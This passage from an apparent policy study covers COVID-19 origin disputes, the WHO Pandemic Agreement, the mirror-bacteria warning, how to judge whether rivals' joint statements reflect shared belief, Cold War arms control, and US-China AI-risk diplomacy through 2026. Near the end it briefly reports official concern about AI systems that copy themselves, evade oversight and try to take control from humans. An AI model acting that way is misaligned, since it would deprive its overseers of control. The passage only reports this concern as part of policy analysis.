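Most virologists who have published on the question favour the first account, because the earliest known cases clustered around the market and swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Some American intelligence agencies lean towards the second, mostly with low confidence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, and the US National Institutes of Health partly funded some of this work through a grant to another organisation. Beijing promotes the third, for which there is little evidence. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the virus's origins judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. But it could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the early patients' viral sequences or the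 details about the Wuhan laboratories that the group had requested.

Other information became unavailable. In July 2021, China rejected a WHO proposal to audit laboratories in Wuhan. In early 2023, Chinese scientists posted the data from the market swabs to an international database, but the data disappeared after foreign researchers noticed them.

Many Americans took this secrecy as a sign of guilt, but it was weak evidence, because China had also hidden the SARS outbreak, which came from animals. If a government would withhold its records after 90 per cent of laboratory leaks and 75 per cent of natural outbreaks that its officials had mishandled, a minister who began with even odds should raise the probability of a leak only to about 55 per cent. Withholding the records did damage mainly by preventing anyone else from settling the question.

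### Why blame displaced common cause

Both governments had handled the early epidemic badly, and blaming a foreign culprit drew attention away from their mistakes. The accusations also made China less likely to release the missing evidence. Once American politicians were demanding that China pay compensation, Chinese officials had to expect that anything they released would be used against them. Each refusal strengthened American suspicion. In Sears's terms, leaders soon described the rival, rather than the virus, as the threat.

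Rivals also competed over vaccines. The Soviet Union had been willing to have its smallpox vaccine distributed under the WHO's name, but in 2021 China and the United States each donated COVID-19 vaccines to show their own generosity. China never approved the leading American vaccines for general use on the mainland.

Joint work shrank as well. In April 2020 the US National Institutes of Health ended the grant supporting research in Wuhan, and Trump suspended American payments to the WHO, accusing it of favouring China. The dispute has continued despite a thaw between the two presidents. When the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), its fact sheet on Xi's state visit in September 2026, the site's menu still listed a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19" among its featured items.

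Perhaps the rivalry had already decided all this before anyone fell ill. The argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals can agree quickly on what caused an outbreak only if each has people on the spot whom it trusts.
2. The worsening relationship had removed many of those people. Between 2017 and the start of the pandemic, the CDC cut its Beijing office from about 47 staff to about 14, and the American who trained field epidemiologists inside China's own disease-control agency left in July 2019.
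3. When the outbreak came, each government therefore had to judge the other from a distance, at a time when it already suspected the worst.

The best evidence for this view is that the staff cuts came before the pandemic. They probably also deprived Washington of some early warning. But the superpowers worked together on smallpox during the Vietnam War, when their relations were at least as bad. Cold War hostility did not make blame permanent, either. In the 1980s Soviet propaganda accused the US military of creating AIDS, but Moscow largely dropped the story in 1987 after American officials made it an obstacle to joint research. Trump's friendly words in January 2020, nine days after he signed a trade deal with China, also suggest that the quarrel was not yet inevitable.

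The character of the disease probably mattered as much as the rivalry. Smallpox was ancient and wasn't associated with any one country, whereas COVID-19 was new and began in a Chinese city, near a laboratory that Americans had helped to fund. A pandemic that began in a third country would be a better test. The nearest example is the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where China and the United States both sent medical teams and worked together. But relations between them were better then, so either the origin of the disease or the weaker rivalry could explain their cooperation.

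### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments outside the quarrel tried to repair the system without resolving the dispute. On 20 May 2025 the WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the first legally binding instrument of its kind. It covers both laboratory safety and diseases that jump from animals to people, so governments could accept it without agreeing on how COVID-19 began.

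In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. China voted in favour. The United States did not vote, because Trump had ended its participation in the talks when he ordered the country out of the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His order cited the organisation's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan" and China's far smaller payments towards its budget. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and the United States has also rejected recent amendments to the health regulations. A dispute over blame for the pandemic was therefore part of the reason Washington left the organisation that had once allowed rivals to share credit for eradicating smallpox.

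The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, drug companies that joined the system would give the WHO access to up to a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, donating at least half of that.

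Negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026, but on 1 May they agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026). At the September round, they still had to decide what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Delegates described the mood as calm, and several saw no reason to rush. That month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects disagreed.

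In early November, Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). By mid-November, governments had recommitted to finishing the annex for the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Much of the argument is between poorer countries, which want guaranteed access to vaccines, and richer ones with drug industries. Even if they settle it, the agreement will not bind the home country of several of the world's largest vaccine makers.

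### A warning before any harm

All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would use the reverse. Nobody has made them, and in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. The 38 scientists argued that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria's molecules, and that the viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and kill people, animals and crops. Two of the scientists estimated in Think Global Health that somebody might succeed in making them in 10 to 30 years.

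This is a forecast about an organism that does not exist, so it could be wrong. Independent confirmation is also limited, because the German government advisory committee that supported the main findings in 2025 examined the same analysis. The scientists' own history is stronger evidence, since some of them had spent years working towards mirror bacteria and were now arguing against their own project. Think Global Health reports that all research aimed at creating the organisms has stopped, as far as the two scientists know.

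Restraint should be unusually easy with mirror bacteria. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) compares them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners an advantage and already existed when governments first tried to control them. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, and they offer no obvious military advantage because they would attack everyone. Chemists can also make useful mirror-image molecules without them. In the two-state model, G is therefore close to zero, so even a small chance of catastrophe is enough reason to stop. There are also no deaths for rivals to blame on each other.

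Chinese scientists were part of the warning from the start. Chenli Liu of Shenzhen, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Xinguang Zhu of Shanghai were among the 38, and WHO lists China as one of nine countries where the group worked. That is a much better position than in the nuclear winter debate, which Soviet scientists joined only after Americans and West Europeans had done the calculations. China also has a practical stake. According to BBC Science Focus, the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou is a leader in making large mirror-image enzymes, which have medical uses but could also be steps towards a mirror cell. Scientists have not agreed how far along that path research should go, and a strict limit could hurt Chinese researchers more than most.

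The US government has acted first. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, says some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance" and bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including mirror life. It also tightens the rules on work in what it calls countries of concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which the Chinese news site reposted from a science magazine, reports that the policy bans federal funding for researchers in China. So the policy commits Washington to avoiding a shared danger, but it also cuts off some of the Chinese scientists who could help explain that danger in Beijing.

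The September 2026 Huxiu article reports that no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life and that scientists were divided over a ban. It treats the subject as one part of an American funding dispute. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government has adopted a matching rule. Beijing would give up almost nothing by banning funding only for complete mirror organisms, so its silence is hard to interpret. Officials may not see a danger at least ten years away as urgent, may be waiting for scientists to agree on where to draw the line, or may not have considered the question.

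## How to tell a shared belief from a shared statement

Beijing's silence about mirror bacteria is hard to interpret, but its signature on a joint declaration might be just as hard. Governments that fear a danger will usually sign a statement about it, but so will many that don't, because signing is easy and refusing looks bad.

### What a signature proves

When two leaders sign a joint statement in front of cameras, each sees the other do it, and the signing becomes common knowledge. Their belief in the statement becomes common knowledge only if everyone also takes for granted that a leader who doubted it would have refused to sign, and rivals rarely assume that of each other.

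A signature, like a second scientific study, is weak evidence for a claim when it would be almost as likely if the claim were false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Sarn's government fears the flood. If 95 per cent of frightened governments would sign, and 85 per cent of unworried ones would too, the signature raises that probability only to 53 per cent.

A signature is stronger evidence of belief when the statement contradicts what a government has been telling its own side. When Gorbachev and Reagan agreed in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, Gorbachev was dropping an official Soviet belief in victory. Reagan was weakening a threat NATO relied on, which was to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies overran Western Europe. A statement can also matter later. People held DuPont to its 1975 promise about CFCs, and officials who want restraint can quote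 their leader's words to colleagues who do not.

### Four tests

Better evidence comes from acts that a government would be unlikely to perform unless it believed in the danger. Four kinds of act are useful, though each can mislead.

- Conduct that costs something. A government gives up a weapon, a test or an advantage that it could have kept. It may do so for other reasons, such as saving money or embarrassing a rival.
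- Openness to checking. A government lets outsiders confirm what it is doing. It may open only the places where it has nothing to hide.
- Changes in doctrine and budget. War plans, training and spending start to reflect the danger. Much of this is secret, and a published doctrine may differ from the real one.
- The same message at home as abroad. Leaders tell their own generals, party and public what they tell foreigners. Historians can check this best, because they can read the minutes.

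A rival learns more when a government passes these tests than when it fails them. If 40 per cent of frightened governments would admit foreign monitors and only 5 per cent of unworried ones would, admitting them raises the probability that a government is frightened from 50 per cent to 89 per cent. Refusing lowers it only to 39 per cent, because most frightened governments would refuse too. In an assurance game, a frightened government can fail every test.

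### The sentence of 1985 and its return in 2022

In the joint statement from their first meeting, held in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They said that any conflict between their countries could be catastrophic, and that neither would seek military superiority. They also backed the principle of cutting their nuclear arms by half, and promised to agree on ways to verify the cuts.

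Reagan had used nearly the same words in public since 1982, so the sentence was less of a change for him than for Gorbachev. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev repeated it often after he returned to Moscow and played down his quarrel with Reagan over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence plan. Reagan presented the summit at home as a victory in which he had refused to give up SDI.

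On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also called avoiding war between nuclear powers and reducing strategic risks their foremost responsibilities (Xinhua, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022). Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, welcomed the statement as the first time all five had affirmed the principle together. They added that the leaders now had to give their governments instructions to match (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, 2022).

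Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "you have never seen in history". The table shows what the signatories of each statement did next.

| Government | Conduct that fitted the sentence | Conduct that pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1985–91 | Stopped nuclear tests for 18 months; scrapped about 1,850 missiles under the 1987 treaty; agreed to cut strategic warheads | Resumed tests in 1987 |
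| United States, 1985–91 | Scrapped about 850 missiles under the 1987 treaty; agreed to cut strategic warheads | Went on testing; passed the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty in 1986; continued SDI |
| Russia, from 2022 | Reaffirmed the sentence in November 2022 | Made nuclear threats; suspended the New START treaty in 2023; widened its conditions for nuclear use in 2024 |
| United States, from 2022 | Cancelled a missile test in spring 2022 so that Moscow would not misread it | Renewed its whole arsenal; began a national missile defence in 2025 |
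| China, from 2022 | Kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first | Expanded its arsenal, towards 1,500 warheads by 2035 on the Pentagon's 2022 estimate |
| Britain and France, from 2022 | Little visible change | Went on building new missile submarines |

The 1985 statement came during negotiations from which both leaders wanted results, while the 2022 statement committed nobody to a next step. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Extending New START and Revitalizing Great Power Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argued that limits on existing arsenals and other kinds of nuclear cooperation between the two countries depend on each other, so the treaty's end may weaken that cooperation too.

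None of this shows that Putin thinks he could win a nuclear war. To the extent his threats worked, they did so because Western leaders feared such a war and he knew it, as in the game of chicken from the two-state model. Russia may well have meant the sentence, since its conduct shows that a government can share a fear and still exploit it in others. China's expansion is also ambiguous, because a country with a small arsenal might build more missiles to make sure that nobody could win a war against it.

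### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev had announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration declined because it wanted to keep developing new weapons. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more for a while, and that it might be cheating with small explosions at its main test site in Kazakhstan.

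By October 1985 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who had edited the Soviet book on nuclear winter, was advising Gorbachev. That month, at a conference in Copenhagen, he met Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), Velikhov suggested that a credible third party might come to check that the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons.

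Von Hippel found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless Washington joined the moratorium, and the administration forbade the US Geological Survey to take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group. Velikhov, on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov had just come back from Chernobyl, where he had taken a large dose of radiation while helping to contain the accident.

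The NRDC raised $1 million from American foundations, and by July university seismologists had set up portable instruments on granite within about 200 kilometres of the test site. Their first recordings showed earthquakes but no explosions. When Gorbachev put the project to the Politburo, its hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners in without getting anything in return. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested to Velikhov that they drop the project. Velikhov told von Hippel he had replied that the seismologists were already there.

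That month Velikhov also had von Hippel explain to Gorbachev how outsiders could detect a hidden test. American opponents of a ban had argued that the Soviet Union might hide a test by setting off a bomb during an earthquake. Von Hippel showed a recording from Norway in which an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands drowned out a Soviet explosion with a few per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Most of the earthquake's signal was at low frequencies, and the explosion appeared once seismologists filtered these out. Gorbachev's reaction was reserved, but the meeting was on the front page of *Pravda* the next day.

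In early 1987 Gorbachev was refusing deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. Velikhov and others had privately advised him to make the cuts anyway, arguing that missile defences in space would fail. That February Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb whom the Politburo had just let back from internal exile, made the same case publicly at a Moscow forum. According to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), Sakharov's public argument helped persuade the Politburo to separate missile cuts from SDI, and the missile treaty followed that December.

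The KGB bugged Sakharov's flat while he prepared the speech with von Hippel and another American, and sent Gorbachev the transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly plain facts about the balance of forces. A leader who was only putting on a show for foreigners would have had little reason to study those facts.

The project passes the tests fairly well. The halt to testing hurt the Soviet weapons laboratories more with each month that the Americans kept testing, and the Politburo's resistance shows that admitting the monitors was also a serious concession. Gorbachev's private remarks to the Politburo after Chernobyl had the same tone as his speeches. But the instruments could confirm only the halt to testing, not what the General Staff expected from a war. Much of the inside account also comes from von Hippel, who took part, and Velikhov is the only source for the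 exchange with Gorbachev.

The evidence had less effect in Washington. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet halt continued, but the administration did not change its position. Gorbachev allowed testing to resume in February 1987. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that networks of Western and Soviet experts reached both capitals, but whether they could get a hearing and build a winning coalition depended on each country's political institutions. In Moscow, it seems, one adviser with access to the leader could accomplish a lot. Risse-Kappen hesitates to call these networks epistemic communities, because values held them together more than agreed knowledge did, and their expertise won official recognition only once Gorbachev took power.

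Velikhov and the NRDC arranged more visits. In 1987 they took members of Congress and reporters to a radar station in Siberia whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Three years later the Soviet government began to tear down the station. In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a real warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

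While it was opening these nuclear sites, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In April 1972 the American, British and Soviet governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

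Around 1973, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention but before it took effect in 1975, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, which studied diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to defend that story, and some scientists there found it plausible. The official story did not change until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind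 of the military compound. As with CFC-11, the wind had left evidence that the government could not withdraw, but foreigners had to wait 13 years to collect it.

The Soviet signature meant very little by any of the four tests. The government gave up nothing, admitted no inspectors, spent more on the weapons, and told its own scientists the opposite of what it told the world. In 1975, though, an outsider could have established only that the signature was weak evidence of what the government believed. Outsiders could not see the budget, and Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

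The Americans signed sincerely, but their signature did not persuade Moscow either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans had a secret programme of their own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of one. For almost twenty years Soviet scientists had justified their work by a threat that did not exist, and a treaty without inspectors gave them no reason to doubt that the threat was real.

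It is unclear what the Soviet leaders themselves thought. They may have believed that these weapons would harm Americans but not Soviet citizens, in which case they did not see a mutual risk. They may equally have feared the weapons and assumed that the other side was cheating. In either case, Haydn Belfield was right to question Nathan Sears's decision to count biological weapons as a success. Alibek also said that Gorbachev approved a new five-year plan for the programme in early 1986, a few months before the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan. If so, Gorbachev passed the tests on one danger and failed them on another, so observers have to apply the tests to each danger separately.

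### Did the superpowers ever accept mutual vulnerability?

Several scholars doubt that the superpowers' words about nuclear war matched their conduct, although the nuclear case looks like the best example of such a match. They dispute the theory of Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, whose 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* opens with the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence. Jervis held that once each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can win a war. If he was right, the superpowers should have stayed at peace, had few crises and gained little from having more weapons than the other, so continuing the arms race would have been pointless.

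The superpowers continued their arms race anyway. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Green uses some 20,000 pages of archival documents to study American decisions between 1969 and 1979. He argues that the nuclear balance was delicate because a more accurate missile or better submarine tracking could make one side doubt whether enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. American leaders sought such advances because they expected them to strengthen deterrence, reassure allies and make Moscow spend money on catching up. They used arms control to limit the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union was strong, but not their quality, where the United States was ahead.

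Green found a document in which the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because "they increase the problems of verification". Green also found that American leaders were unsure whether Moscow accepted that a nuclear war was unwinnable, which gave them a further reason to compete.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a broader case in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. They ask why nuclear powers still compete for allies, territory and better weapons if they are safe from one another. They argue that mutual destruction does not guarantee peace, and that advances in accuracy and sensors are making it easier to find and destroy an enemy's weapons. If they and Green are right, governments that behaved as though they might escape mutual vulnerability cannot have shared a settled belief in it.

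Jervis conceded several factual points in his reply in Gavin, *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*. He accepted that American leaders had never been comfortable with vulnerability, that their hope of escaping it was stronger than he had realised, and that Soviet submarines had been easier to find than he had assumed. He also admitted that he had said little about leaders' rejection of his theory because he was trying to change American policy, and dwelling on it would have weakened his case.

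He held to his main point. He replied that American leaders wanted an edge in case war came, but that they and their Soviet counterparts acted as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster when they bargained, handled crises or tried to avoid them.

The same fear of war can produce both an arms race and a long peace, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 points in a full nuclear war. A new missile gains its owner 3 points, takes 3 from the rival, and raises the chance of war by 0.01 percentage points, an average loss of 1 point for each side. A side that builds alone gains 2 points. If both build, each loses 2, but a side that holds back while its rival builds loses 4. Each side therefore builds, whatever the other does. Neither would launch an attack that carried an even chance of full retaliation, because it would lose 5,000 points on average.

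The historical record gives this reply fair support. George Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, points out that in October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into helping him over Vietnam, but gained nothing from it. He adds that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam peace talks, the 1973 Middle East war or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Green himself accepts that neither side escaped the stalemate.

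Reviewers of Green's book also found a gap in the documents. In *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), Fiona Cunningham notes that American leaders never worked out how a bigger arsenal would help them in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy several American cities. Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory that Green attacks, concedes that the theory needs qualifying and that some Soviet uncertainty about surviving a first strike was probably justified. But he found few passages in which American officials argued for accurate missiles as a way to remove the Soviet ability to retaliate.

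Some of the competition even served an aim the superpowers shared, keeping West Germany from building a bomb. As Cameron explains, the United States kept improving its arsenal partly to reassure West Germany and other allies, who then had less reason to build nuclear weapons of their own. Moscow feared a German bomb more than almost anything else, so it gained something from these improvements even though they threatened it.

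If an arms race and an arms treaty both count as signs of a shared fear, no evidence could count against the claim that rivals shared it. The claim would be weaker if leaders had pressed on in crises where they expected all-out war, but American and Soviet leaders did not. Even if both sides had the same fear, Green's point about uncertainty still holds. American leaders who could not tell whether Moscow thought a war was winnable kept arming, and most of the Soviet officials whom Hines interviewed had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Much of the arms race probably reflected parallel belief, with each side fearing war without being confident that the other did.

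In their 1985 Geneva statement, Reagan and Gorbachev promised never to fight a nuclear war and not to seek military superiority. They kept the first promise better than the second. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the talks that led to the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, questions the usual view that the two governments had come to mean the same thing by "strategic stability". Soviet negotiators wanted to keep both countries vulnerable to attack and so restrain the American build-up, while Reagan continued to pursue a missile defence that would have ended the vulnerability of the United States.

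## What the United States and China say about AI risk

American and Soviet negotiators spoke of "strategic stability" for years without clearly meaning the same thing by it. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping used the phrase in Beijing to describe the relationship they wanted between their countries. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of that summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed stability, but Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Their statements about AI, which go back to 2023, need the same line-by-line comparison.

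### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said the harm could come from misuse or from a failure to keep the models doing what people intended, and they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration committed them to little beyond research and further summits, but it is probably still the fullest statement of the danger that both the American and Chinese governments have signed.

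The two governments' positions later diverged. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges there. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement but the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

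American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. Both governments have repeated these complaints since.

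Six months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it. China's delay is mild evidence that its officials took the wording seriously, though they may only have been withholding a concession. The commitment required little of either government, because few leaders would want a machine to make that decision for them, and neither side can inspect the software in the other's command system.

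### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of developing the technology and governing it better, but mentioned no particular danger. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the two sides could get beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

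The AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to discuss tariffs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Because trade officials handle the AI talks, the subject has a regular meeting, but a dispute over tariffs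 could stop the talks.

Xi made his state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government published at the end of the visit.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
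| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference is mostly harmless, but it could mislead specialists, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A scientist in Beijing might think the American text is about the most extreme dangers, when the White House means AI in general.

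Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what sort of notice the two sides would give each other. The 1963 hotline needed no such definition because the leaders could use it for any message. An alert system does need one, because each government will want to know what the other's silence means. Suppose Norland thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Sarn had a serious rockfall in its tunnels this month. If the two have agreed what a serious rockfall is, and Sarn reports nine in ten of them, a month of silence lowers Norland's estimate to about 2 per cent. If Sarn decides for itself what to report, and reports only three in ten, silence lowers the estimate only to 15 per cent. The September texts contain nothing comparable to the reporting duties in the convention that followed Chernobyl.

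Officials on both sides then indicated that they wanted the dialogue's role to be limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted the UN to be the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

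Some of the most substantial commitments appear only in Bessent's statements. In New York on 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The September texts do not mention testing.

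Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. It also reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI and to start no major operation without a human involved. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. Bessent's account may be accurate, but a promise that only one side has described is poor evidence of what the other side believes.

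The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but there seems to have been no public report of a separate session by early December. The two presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unfinished tariff business is likely to dominate their meeting, and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Dangers in the domestic documents

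Diplomats choose words that the other side will accept, so it helps to look at what each government tells its own companies and officials. Siddiqui and colleagues studied 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Most came from government bodies and AI companies, and two were draft AI laws by Chinese scholars. Researchers who read both languages extracted 430 passages, sorted them by the danger or remedy they discussed, and graded the agreement between the two countries on each as strong, moderate or weak. They deliberately left out international declarations, so the study is a rough version of the test of whether governments send the same message at home as abroad.

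The researchers found strong agreement on only two of the dangers they tracked, that people cannot see how an AI system works and that it may be unreliable. They graded agreement on dangerous capabilities as moderate, which hides a lot of variation:

- Weapons. Agreement on chemical and biological weapons was fairly strong, though Chinese bodies raised them less often. A Chinese standard for AI services mentioned such weapons in one draft and dropped them from the next. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but filed it under illegal content, the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials asked a different question, whether a model would help someone build a weapon more than the internet already does.
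- Cyberattack. Both countries worried that AI could write malicious software. The Americans also worried about improving a rival's ability to attack them.
- Loss of control. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of it in the United States.

Two researchers graded each overlap separately and then settled their differences, but the team did not calculate how often they agreed. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in finding common ground. The bigger problem is the age of the evidence, since 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order that Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

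China has since moved closer to the old American position. In September 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It covers AI that helps people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, AI that launches cyberattacks automatically, and future systems that might gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. But in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought risks China had never met. This is better evidence of concern than anything he has said beside Trump, because he was speaking to his own side.

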